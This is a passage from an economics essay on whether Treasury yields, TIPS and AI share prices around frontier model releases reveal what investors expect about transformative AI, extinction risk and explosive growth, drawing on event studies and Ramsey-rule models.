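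The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 of the releases and to a later date around the time of the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi treat a move to an earlier date as good news about the rate of progress. They estimated a separate effect for each group of releases.

| Forecast arrival of general AI | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
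|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved nearer (17 releases) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Moved further away (13 releases) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The table shows corrected p-values. Yields fell significantly around the good-news releases in three of the four tests, and the permutation result would remain significant if its p-value were doubled to account for testing two windows. Yields did not move unusually around the other releases.

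A significant result for one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ, especially when both are small. Andrews and Farboodi's third test handles this better by ranking the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then comparing the two rankings. Over 15-day windows, yields tended to fall most where the forecast date came forward most. The rank correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS (1 would mean identical rankings), and the corrected p-value for all maturities was 0.003. Over 30-day windows, the correlation for the same bonds dropped to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rose to 0.441.

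Yields didn't rise after bad news about AI, although they should have if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been bad. Metaculus also asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters raised their probability by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. But the probability had already passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so almost all of the difference between the two groups comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. That difference explains little about 2025, when more than half of the releases took place.

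Around the good-news releases, ordinary Treasury yields fell by similar amounts at all maturities, and TIPS yields fell most at the shortest ones. This is also puzzling, because news about a distant transformation should mainly affect long-term bonds. A two-year bond matures long before most forecasters expect growth to take off, so a fall in its yield suggests that something more immediate was changing, such as expectations about the Federal Reserve's next decisions or the economy over the next two years.

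### Were investors less worried about extinction?

If investors came to see either extinction or extreme abundance as less likely, yields would fall, but the relative price of two bonds that mature on the same date would not change, as derived earlier.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared the price of an ordinary zero-coupon Treasury bond with that of an inflation-linked one maturing on the same day. The ordinary bond became more expensive relative to the inflation-linked one around model releases. The change was marginally significant at a maturity of nine years and more significant at longer maturities. They write that they "strongly reject" the idea that a change in the chance of extinction or abundance was the only cause, which is confident wording given that the result is only marginally significant at nine years.

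The ratio probably rose because investors expected lower inflation, which makes ordinary bonds more attractive. But lower expected inflation does not explain why inflation-linked yields also fell. Investors could have become less afraid of extinction, which would lower both yields, and separately come to expect less inflation, which would raise the ratio. The test rules out fear of extinction as the only thing that changed, but a drop in that fear could still account for the whole fall in real yields.

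### What the fall would mean in the simplest model

To infer from the fall in yields how beliefs had changed, Andrews and Farboodi calculated real forward rates for loans starting in ten years. Forward rates are the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for future loans. Around the average model release, these ten-year-ahead rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates.

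Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + h + γg, the fall in yields could mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth (g) by 0.049 percentage points, assuming that γ is 2. It could also mean that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (h), either extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points, or that they did some of both. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would also lower rates, but it would lower them more for longer loans, and Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign of that pattern.

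They consider these numbers surprisingly large. Multiplied by 30 releases, the numbers come to 1.47 percentage points less growth a year, or a yearly chance of an extreme outcome that is 2.93 percentage points lower. Investors who cut that chance by 2.93 points must have initially thought it was at least 2.93% a year, or 59% over 30 years. By the Ramsey rule, that belief alone would have pushed the real rate to almost 3%, nearly twice the actual 30-year rate at the end of 2022.

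Part of the problem is that the multiplication counts many of the same daily falls two or more times. Thirty windows of 60 trading days add up to 1,800 days, but the whole 38-month period had only about 800. The figure for a single release doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on a model that assumes people can insure themselves against every risk and that each person's consumption matters only as part of the total. Andrews and Farboodi call these assumptions implausible, and they discuss other models in which yields could fall even though investors expect faster growth.

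Andrews and Farboodi's conclusions have changed over time. The first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, fear extinction less, or both. When the second version came out in September 2025, the blog Marginal Revolution answered the question in its title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". The July 2026 version comes closer to "yes". It argues that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to it, but it does not settle what investors expect AI to do.

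That reading is reasonable given the study's broad definition of transformative AI, but the movement in yields isn't evidence that investors expect 30% growth. Much smaller changes in expected inflation, wages or monetary policy could also move yields after AI news.

### Open and closed models

The flagship models of all four companies are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the companies or their partners. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The economist Daniel Björkegren, whose work Andrews and Farboodi build on, asked whether yields respond differently to closed and open-weight releases.

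He compared roughly two dozen releases of each kind between November 2022 and August 2025. His regression follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. It estimates separate effects for open and closed models and allows for overlap between these windows. The table shows the total change in yields by the end of the window, in basis points, with p-values in brackets.

| Bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
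|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |
| 30-year TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effects largely cancelled out and the remaining fall was not statistically significant. AI releases as a whole may therefore have moved yields much less than the releases of the four leading companies suggest.

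The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. When Björkegren compared median changes with those around random dates, most of the rise was within the normal range. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust.

Open models have also tended to be less capable than the best closed ones, and more of them come from China. Björkegren therefore split the releases by Arena score, by how close they were to the best models, by the open models' country of origin and by whether Metaculus forecasts moved nearer. None of these consistently explained the difference between open and closed releases. The Metaculus result fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the direction in which forecasts move matters a great deal. Their main analysis covered only closed models. Björkegren found some sign that good news lowered yields more for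 closed models than for open ones, but his estimates for these smaller groups were extremely imprecise.

When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the declines were less statistically significant.

Björkegren offers several possible explanations. Open models let a wider range of companies build AI products, which could increase borrowing and investment. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Any of these would push yields up, and he cannot distinguish between them with his data.

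### Leaks and other news

Yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before good-news releases. In Björkegren's data, about 70% of the total fall in 30-year yields around closed releases had happened by the day before the release. This could be because information leaks. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the evaluation organisation METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week early, and that the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. The writer Ethan Mollick had early access to Google's Gemini Advanced.

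Early access for a few testers is a weak explanation for a fall in Treasury yields before a release, because traders in one of the world's largest markets would have had to learn what the testers knew and consider it important for the whole economy. Rumours and company announcements could have spread the news more widely, but something unrelated to AI could also have pushed yields down.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) report in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 releases, compared with 9.0 over fifteen days. Most of the fall would then have happened close to the releases, which makes it easier to connect with AI because a shorter window leaves less room for unrelated news.

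Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. A bank failure can lower Treasury yields on its own, because it makes investors want safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis leaving out each release date in turn, and the results barely changed. They then left out every possible pair and set of three. Yields still fell around good-news releases each time, but when some combinations were left out, the fall was no longer statistically significant.

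Yields on longer-term bonds still fell significantly around good-news releases when the researchers controlled for surprises in economic data, expected stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. The result also held when they drew the random comparison dates from the calendars of Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and releases of inflation, employment or retail sales data. These checks make it less likely that AI companies happened to release models at times when yields usually fall. But with only 30 release dates, other news that happened to arrive near one of them could still have affected the result.

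The most reassuring check is that the pattern continued in 2025, after the period covered by the study's second version (2023 and 2024). Yields fell again around that year's nine good-news releases, although nine are too few for a precise estimate. The estimates for the other releases were much less stable and changed direction between years.

Share prices provide mixed evidence that investors react to model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in either the S&P 500 or the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares of the companies most exposed to AI outperformed those of the least exposed in the days around 29 major releases. The gap was smaller around 36 less important releases.

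### Other kinds of AI news

Yields have risen on some AI news. Two economists at AMRO, an organisation that monitors East Asian economies, studied 14 bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026), the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on the days when the companies announced these sales than on other days. Real yields accounted for about 3.1 basis points of the difference.

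The AMRO economists think investors wanted a higher return for buying so much new long-term debt, and that the sales may have shown how much investment the AI boom would need. This fits the idea that corporate borrowing pushes rates up. Fourteen sales are an even smaller sample than 30 releases, but a one-day window makes it easier to exclude other news. The economists also left out two announcements that coincided with major economic data.

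Bad news about AI companies sometimes seems to lower bond yields. *本月第二次，AI领域上演“砸塌美债收益率”式大跌* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailianshe), describes two examples from October 2026. On 8 October, reports that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought sent technology shares down, and Treasury yields also fell. On 14 October, yields rose on high inflation figures but then lost the increase as worries spread about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

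The next day, the 30-year yield fell by ten basis points to 5.43%, even though two more reports showed higher inflation than expected. In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the fall to worries about AI and growth. This one-day fall fits the Ramsey rule and was about as large as the average fall that Andrews and Farboodi found over several weeks.

Three weeks later, AI shares fell sharply again but long-term yields hardly moved, according to *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026). Brooks took this as a sign that government deficits, not the AI boom, were keeping yields high.

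## Could good news about AI lower real interest rates?

Yields fell around AI releases, possibly because the new models disappointed investors. But good news about AI might also lower real rates in ways that the simple Ramsey rule leaves out. If so, low rates are poor evidence that investors expect little from AI.

A different claim about AI and interest rates is common in US politics. According to Krugman's *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Kevin Warsh, now the chair of the Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have argued that AI will cut production costs and inflation, so the Fed can cut rates now. Lower inflation would reduce nominal yields, but it would not explain why investors accept a lower real return for 30 years.

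### Uncertainty about growth

Uncertainty about growth lowers the real rate through the term −½γ²v in the Ramsey rule. The effect is small if each year's surprise is independent of the last, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate has a larger effect, because the same error repeats every year.

Suppose growth will be the same every year but investors don't know what it will be. Their beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After T years, the logarithm of consumption has risen by μT on average, with a variance of σ²T². Averaging marginal utility over these outcomes gives a T-year yield of

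y = ρ + h + γμ − ½γ²σ²T.

Suppose γ is 2, and news about AI raises expected growth by one percentage point but also raises σ from zero to two points. The extra growth adds two points to every yield. The uncertainty lowers the ten-year yield by 0.8 points and the 30-year yield by 2.4 points. The ten-year yield therefore rises by 1.2 points, while the 30-year yield falls by 0.4.

Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign of this pattern in loans that start in ten years. Around AI releases, rates fell by about the same amount for one-year and ten-year loans. The slope was very slightly positive, and 38% of the random sets of dates gave a lower slope.

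Even so, uncertainty can keep the real rate from rising much when expected growth is high. In Wachter and Wachter's model, occasional booms multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7, and nobody knows how many booms will come. They set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution to 1, so a guaranteed rise in growth from 2% to 7% would add five percentage points to the real rate. When expected growth is about 7% but highly uncertain, the rate rises by only about half a point, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

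An unlikely boom has a limited effect on a safe rate, however large the boom. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that everyone's consumption will jump tenfold. This adds 36 percentage points to expected growth, but with log utility it adds less than four points to the one-year real rate, because in the other 96% of cases a unit of consumption next year is worth as much as before.

### Gains that go to other people

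The Ramsey rule uses average consumption, but the people who buy safe bonds may not share in average growth. In Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, workers who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky capital try to save more before AI replaces them. Maresca calls this "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). In this scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Yields fall slightly at all maturities, even if people adopt AI very quickly.

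For example, suppose workers and owners of capital each consume one unit today, and over 30 years total consumption rises twentyfold while workers' consumption halves. With log utility and no time preference, the Ramsey rule applied to average consumption gives a real rate of 10.5%. But the workers would lend at any rate above −2.3%, because an extra unit of consumption will matter twice as much to them once their consumption has halved.

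The owners would borrow at any rate below 13%. If they could borrow freely, they would bid the rate up, and the workers would get a share of the growth as interest. So the rate can stay low only if something stops the owners from borrowing more. In Maresca's model, the expected return on shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percentage points above the safe rate. Owners who don't borrow to invest are giving up a large expected profit, so they must either lack access to credit or consider the investment very risky.

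Limits on borrowing also weaken Chow and colleagues' argument that a rich elite's wish to spend early would dominate, because the elite would have to borrow against its future gains to spend early.

Investors who can buy shares might protect themselves differently. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote to Chen's specifications, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI that displaces their consumption.

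### More saving by the rich

Rates could also fall because the winners save so much. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that owners of capital value wealth for its own sake. Their utility each year is log c + θW, where c is their consumption, W is their wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. Once consumption and wealth have settled at constant levels, two conditions hold:

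R = ρ − θc and c = RW.

The first is the Euler equation for the real rate R, with the enjoyment of wealth as an extra reason to save. The second means that owners consume exactly what their wealth earns. Combining them gives

R = ρ / (1 + θW).

If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the real rate is 2%. If wealth then quadruples, θW rises to 4 and the rate falls to 0.8%. Extinction risk acts like a higher ρ, so greater wealth also weakens its effect on the rate. With θW at 4, an extinction hazard of 5% a year adds only one percentage point.

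AI makes the owners of data centres richer because the data centres take over tasks that workers used to do. The economy can then settle in one of two states, one with little AI capital and the other with a lot of it and a lower interest rate. Wages are higher in the second state, but workers receive a smaller share of total income.

The economy can move from the first state to the second only if investors are too optimistic about AI for a period. They invest heavily and cut their consumption to pay for it, which pushes the real rate up. If the optimism fades too soon, the economy returns to the first state.

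Caballero interprets the fall in long-term yields around AI releases as news about the second state. But if the releases had also encouraged an investment boom, short-term real yields should have risen. Instead, short-term TIPS yields fell more than long-term ones around the good-news releases. The formula applies only once growth has stopped, so it is a poor guide to rates during decades of rapid growth.

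### Safer government debt

US Treasury yields include some compensation for the risk that the government's finances will get worse. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth reduces this risk, because tax revenue rises with incomes while much government spending does not. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care for the elderly. Faster growth would have the opposite effect.

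They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. This estimate assumes, as the CBO does, that real interest rates rise with growth. If real rates stayed the same, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, so the rise in rates cancels only about half of the benefit to bondholders.

Kung and colleagues give two figures for how far nominal yields would fall, 70 and 101 basis points. The debt's average duration may explain the difference, since a 4% rise in price corresponds to a fall in yields of about 70 basis points at a duration of six years and 100 at four. They divide the larger figure into 39 basis points of lower expected inflation, 44 of lower term premium and 17 of extra value that investors place on the convenience of Treasury bonds. Only the last two would lower real yields. With either figure, expected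 growth would need to rise by only about 0.01 percentage points to explain the nine-basis-point fall they found around AI releases.

Bondholders benefit only if the government keeps the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The effect is also limited because once investors consider the debt safe, more growth cannot make it much safer but can keep raising the underlying real rate. Better public finances could therefore mask the effect of a modest acceleration in growth on real interest rates, but not the effect of 30% annual growth.

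### When extra spending keeps its value

Growth doesn't necessarily reduce marginal utility if people compare their consumption with others'. In models with external habits, utility depends on c − X, where X is a standard set by other people's consumption. The growth term in the Ramsey rule is then γ times the growth rate of c − X.

Suppose a family spends 50 when the standard is 40, and later spends 500 when the standard is 490. It is still 10 ahead, so an extra unit of spending matters as much as before, and growth has not affected the interest rate. This holds only if the absolute gap stays the same. If the standard is always 80% of what the family spends, the gap grows as fast as spending, and the original rule applies.

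New products could have a similar effect. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Paul Scanlon and Philip Trammell on economies in which the variety of goods keeps increasing. If new goods raise the value of extra spending at a rate m each year, the rule becomes

r = ρ + h + γg − m.

Growth has no effect on the rate if m equals γg. With log utility and 30% growth, this would require new goods to make extra spending about 30% more valuable every year.

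In January 2025, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quoted an argument by Nicholas Decker, who distinguished between having more goods and having better ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI mainly improves quality, Decker argued, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future, so people will save more and interest rates may fall.

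Whether this follows depends on γ. Suppose the quality of everything doubles while prices stay the same. A dollar then buys twice as much quality, but people already have twice as much of it, so they value each additional unit less. Together, these effects multiply the value of an extra dollar by 2^(1−γ), so that value rises if γ is below 1, stays the same if γ is 1, and halves if γ is 2.

The argument also holds only if official statistics don't capture the improvement. Statisticians try to count better quality as a lower price. If they succeed, measured prices fall, TIPS payments fall with them, and bondholders don't gain from the better quality. The ordinary Ramsey rule then applies, with the improvement counted as growth.

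Neither external habits nor new goods change the extinction term, h. If people have such preferences, low rates are weak evidence about expected growth but remain evidence that investors don't expect extinction.

### Competition for capital

Other forces push rates up, including borrowing by companies that want to invest in AI. The economist Tyler Cowen compared artificial general intelligence to the arrival of billions of potential workers and thought it could plausibly raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. He doubted saving would keep up, partly because ageing societies are spending their accumulated wealth.

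Some of this borrowing has already begun. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June 2026. In May, 30-year Treasury yields rose to their highest level since 2007, which analysts attributed partly to AI investment. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, point to the large amount of long-term debt that investors must absorb when companies finance data centres with bonds.

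The effect on Treasury yields seems to have been modest. *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, by the bond manager PIMCO, attributes 38 of the 51 basis points by which the ten-year yield rose between late February and late May 2026 to changes in expected short-term rates, and the other 13 to a higher term premium. An excess of long-term debt should mainly raise the term premium. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that yields on many AI companies' bonds have risen relative to Treasury yields. As these bonds become less like Treasury bonds, they compete less with them.

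Good news can also reduce investment for a while. Andrews and Farboodi note that companies may wait for more information before making an investment they cannot undo, and this delay would lower rates. But AI companies borrowed $250 billion in about five months, so they don't appear to be waiting.

Households may also compete for capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human labour and productivity growth jumps to 30% a year. Each household then receives income from AI labour in proportion to (k/K)^λ, where k is the capital it owned when AI arrived and K is the average. Every household receives the same amount if λ is 0, while a household with 10% more capital receives 10% more if λ is 1.

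Everyone therefore wants more capital before AI arrives. Bonds don't count towards a household's share, so borrowers must offer a high rate to persuade anyone to hold them. The table shows first-year interest rates for two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one based on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus.

| Role of wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
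|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Strong (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

The first row corresponds to Chow and colleagues' theory without extinction. Competition more than triples the one-year rate, even though all households save more and so none gets ahead. They initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

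The high rates also depend on the assumption that bonds don't count in the race for wealth. If bonds counted as much as capital, the interest rate would equal the ordinary return on capital, because people would want both equally. That return falls as people accumulate capital, so the race could then lower rates.

In both of Maresca's models, people save more because they fear losing out. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital, so people avoid bonds and interest rates rise. In the 2026 model, many can buy only safe assets, so rates fall. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range, from near 0% to 16%, is too wide to infer growth expectations from a low rate without knowing who can buy which assets.

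### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The explanations for falling yields imply different movements in other prices. Andrews and Farboodi examined several of those prices over the 30 trading days before and after each release.

| Price | Good-news releases | Bad-news releases |
|---|---|---|
| Yields on highly rated corporate bonds | Fell, significantly at some points | Little change |
| Gap between corporate and Treasury yields | Slightly narrower, not significant | Significantly wider |
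| Cost of insuring US government debt for five years | Little lasting change | Little change |
| US dollar | Slightly lower, mostly not significant | Slightly lower, significant only early on |

These results are some evidence against the argument about safer government debt. If good news about AI had made Treasury bonds safer relative to corporate bonds, the gap between their yields should have widened. Kung and colleagues found a tiny widening for the highest-rated corporate bonds, but Andrews and Farboodi found no widening in their larger set of releases. Corporate yields also fell, so the cause probably wasn't specific to the government. But the test isn't conclusive, because good news about AI could also make some corporate bonds safer and keep the gap from widening.

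The insurance prices come from credit default swaps and should have fallen if investors had become less worried about a US default. However, Kung and colleagues attribute the fall in yields to inflation, the term premium and convenience, none of which requires a lower risk of default. Five-year swaps might also not reflect an improvement in public finances that investors expect decades from now, but such a distant improvement would not easily explain why five-year yields fell.

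The dollar's exchange rate doesn't support the idea that AI releases made investors rush into American assets. Treasury trading volumes also didn't change systematically, but prices can move without much trading.

According to PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, a lower term premium explains about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. Better public finances and greater demand for safe assets could both lower the term premium. The other half of the fall reflects lower expected short-term rates, which is consistent with precautionary saving but also with weaker growth or lower inflation.

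Precautionary saving by people who fear losing out to AI conflicts least with this evidence among the explanations that allow growth expectations to rise. It can lower yields on both government and corporate bonds, including short-term yields if people expect to lose income soon. But nobody has shown that this saving caused the falls. Safer government debt may still have contributed, especially at long maturities. Caballero's model may describe where rates will settle after an AI boom, but it doesn't explain the fall in short-term yields. External habits and new goods can explain why faster growth might leave rates flat, but good news would lower rates only if m rose by more than γg.

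Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that none of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after bad news. Investors may also have come to expect less growth or to worry less about extinction. The evidence doesn't rule out rapid growth with low interest rates, particularly if most of the gains go to people who cannot or will not borrow against them. Widely expected extinction is harder to reconcile with low rates, because it gives both workers and owners a reason to save less.

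## What do share prices and company investment add?

AI companies' share prices get far more attention than real interest rates, but high share prices are a poor gauge of whether investors expect transformative AI. They depend on who will earn the profits and on how much an extra dollar will matter to shareholders once it arrives. Still, Chow and colleagues overstated the problem when they called trying to infer investors' expectations from share prices "simply futile" in an appendix to their forum post.

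### Why faster growth can make shares cheaper

In the earlier economy with an ordinary and a rich future, the share price does not reliably show how likely people think the rich future is. With γ equal to 1, the share is worth 1.00 whether people give the rich future a 20% chance or rule it out, because the share pays ten times as much in that future but each unit matters a tenth as much to them. With γ equal to 2, ruling out the rich future raises the share price from 0.41 to 0.50.

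The same thing happens with a share that pays a dividend every year. Suppose dividends grow forever at the same rate g as consumption, and investors discount them at the Ramsey rate, r = ρ + h + γg. If P is the price and D the yearly dividend, then

P/D = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + h + (γ − 1)g).

Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the rate at which investors discount them. The two effects cancel if γ is 1, and the discount rate effect is larger if γ is above 1. The table gives the price-to-dividend ratio when ρ is 2% and nobody expects extinction.

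| Growth | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 3% | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| 5% | No finite price | 50 | 14 |
| 30% | No finite price | 50 | 3 |

Faster growth lowers share prices if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/γ here, is less than one. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues give the condition as greater than one, but their own example fits the correct condition. They cite an estimate of 0.1 from mortgage data, equivalent to a γ of 10, and say that share prices would then fall strongly on news of faster growth. With that γ, the formula above implies that a rise in growth from 2% to 3% would cut prices by 31%. They add that macroeconomists often assume an elasticity below one and finance researchers an elasticity above one, so economists don't agree even on whether faster growth raises or lowers share prices.

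Extinction risk lowers share prices whatever γ is. With log utility, an extinction risk of 1% a year would reduce the ratio from 50 to 33. Investors who expected both explosive growth and a serious risk of extinction might therefore pay more, less or the same for shares.

### Who would collect the profits?

Comparing AI shares with other shares removes much of this ambiguity, because a change in the discount rate affects both. A commenter on the forum appendix recommended making this comparison with the shares of chip makers, which are mostly publicly traded and hard for new companies to displace. Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year, almost exactly the gain Chow and colleagues had calculated for a bet on much higher interest rates.

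But AI could transform the economy without making AI companies very profitable. Chow and colleagues noted that a government might take over a company with such powerful technology, and that companies might promise in advance to give away profits above some threshold. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' profits. Another commenter had heard that Microsoft could receive at most $105 billion from its planned investment in OpenAI, and calculated that this would add $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's market value. Someone replied that the commenter had mistakenly treated the $105 billion as yearly revenue. Because $105 billion was the total, the investment could add at most about 6%, even if OpenAI's technology changed the world. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% when it announced the deal.

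Companies can also lose the profits to competition or spend them on computing power. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its commitments to buy computing power came to $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

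Chow and colleagues also warned that a company outside the stock market might develop transformative AI first, and gave OpenAI as their example. This is less of a problem now. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 in the largest share offering ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI has delayed its own listing, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026).

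Even if every AI company were listed, nobody could observe what its shares would cost if investors did not expect artificial general intelligence. A reader of Chow and colleagues' work made this point about Nvidia, then worth $400 billion. That price is even harder to estimate for Anthropic, whose shares have traded for only two weeks.

### Shares as insurance against AI

People may also pay high prices for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Chen's model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. With a γ of 4, an extra unit of consumption then matters about three times as much to the household. Dividends on AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20%. The household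 will pay extra for AI shares because they pay best when it most needs the money.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares, price ÷ dividend | Other shares, price ÷ dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

At a 1% chance, AI shares have twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. Extinction risk narrows the gap because extinction replaces some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid out as insurance.

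The result depends on households being unable to buy enough shares in the companies that will gain. Chen argues that founders and early investors hold much of the equity and that some of the eventual winners don't exist yet. If households shared fully in the gains, their consumption would rise by 50% in a singularity and they would not need insurance against one. With the same 1% chance of a singularity, AI shares would then cost about 9.1 times their dividends and other shares 8.8 times, compared with 9.5 times for both if a singularity were impossible. So the same expectation about the technology could nearly triple the price of AI shares or slightly lower it, depending on who investors think will benefit.

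In this model, the 1% chance of a singularity also lowers the safe real rate by about 2.4 percentage points, because the household saves more as a precaution against displacement, as workers do in Maresca's 2026 model. High AI share prices and low real rates could therefore have the same cause.

The model's numbers are not realistic. Its safe rate is above 10%, and its AI shares trade at 26.5 times dividends, far cheaper than the actual US stock market. The paper cites the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, as evidence for a premium on AI shares, but faster growth in technology companies' profits could also explain that. Chen also warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but it concerns whether households would block AI development, so the error doesn't affect these prices.

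### What companies' spending implies

Managers who build data centres are also betting on AI. Wachter and Wachter use capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to try to infer what these managers expect. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026, mostly from the companies themselves, total $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

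They reason that the companies would lose money on all this equipment unless AI became much more productive. To calculate how much, they assume that equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what had worn out. Spending of $155 billion then implies that they owned equipment worth $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor x, the most profitable amount of equipment rises by the same factor. Between 2024 and 2027, the companies must replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it from 1 to x, and then replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the three remaining years. Measured in units of the old stock, this comes to

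0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x = 2,452 / 620,

where $2,452 billion is their total spending over the four years. The solution is x = 2.69, which is the source of the productivity boom of about 2.7 in their model.

This one boom would raise GDP by only about 5%, because the AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy. To model larger effects, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They choose 50% because it is the point of greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities in the next table were not estimated from investment data.

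| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Even two more booms would add less than 7% a year to growth from 2024 to 2030. If GDP grew 30% a year, it would increase more than sixfold over those seven years.

The long-run growth estimate of about 7% a year comes mainly from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter assume that shareholders require a real return of about 8%, made up of the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% and a 5% risk premium. If dividends provide only 1 percentage point of that return, growth must provide the other 7. They calculate that producing this growth would require about a 4% chance of a boom each year after 2030.

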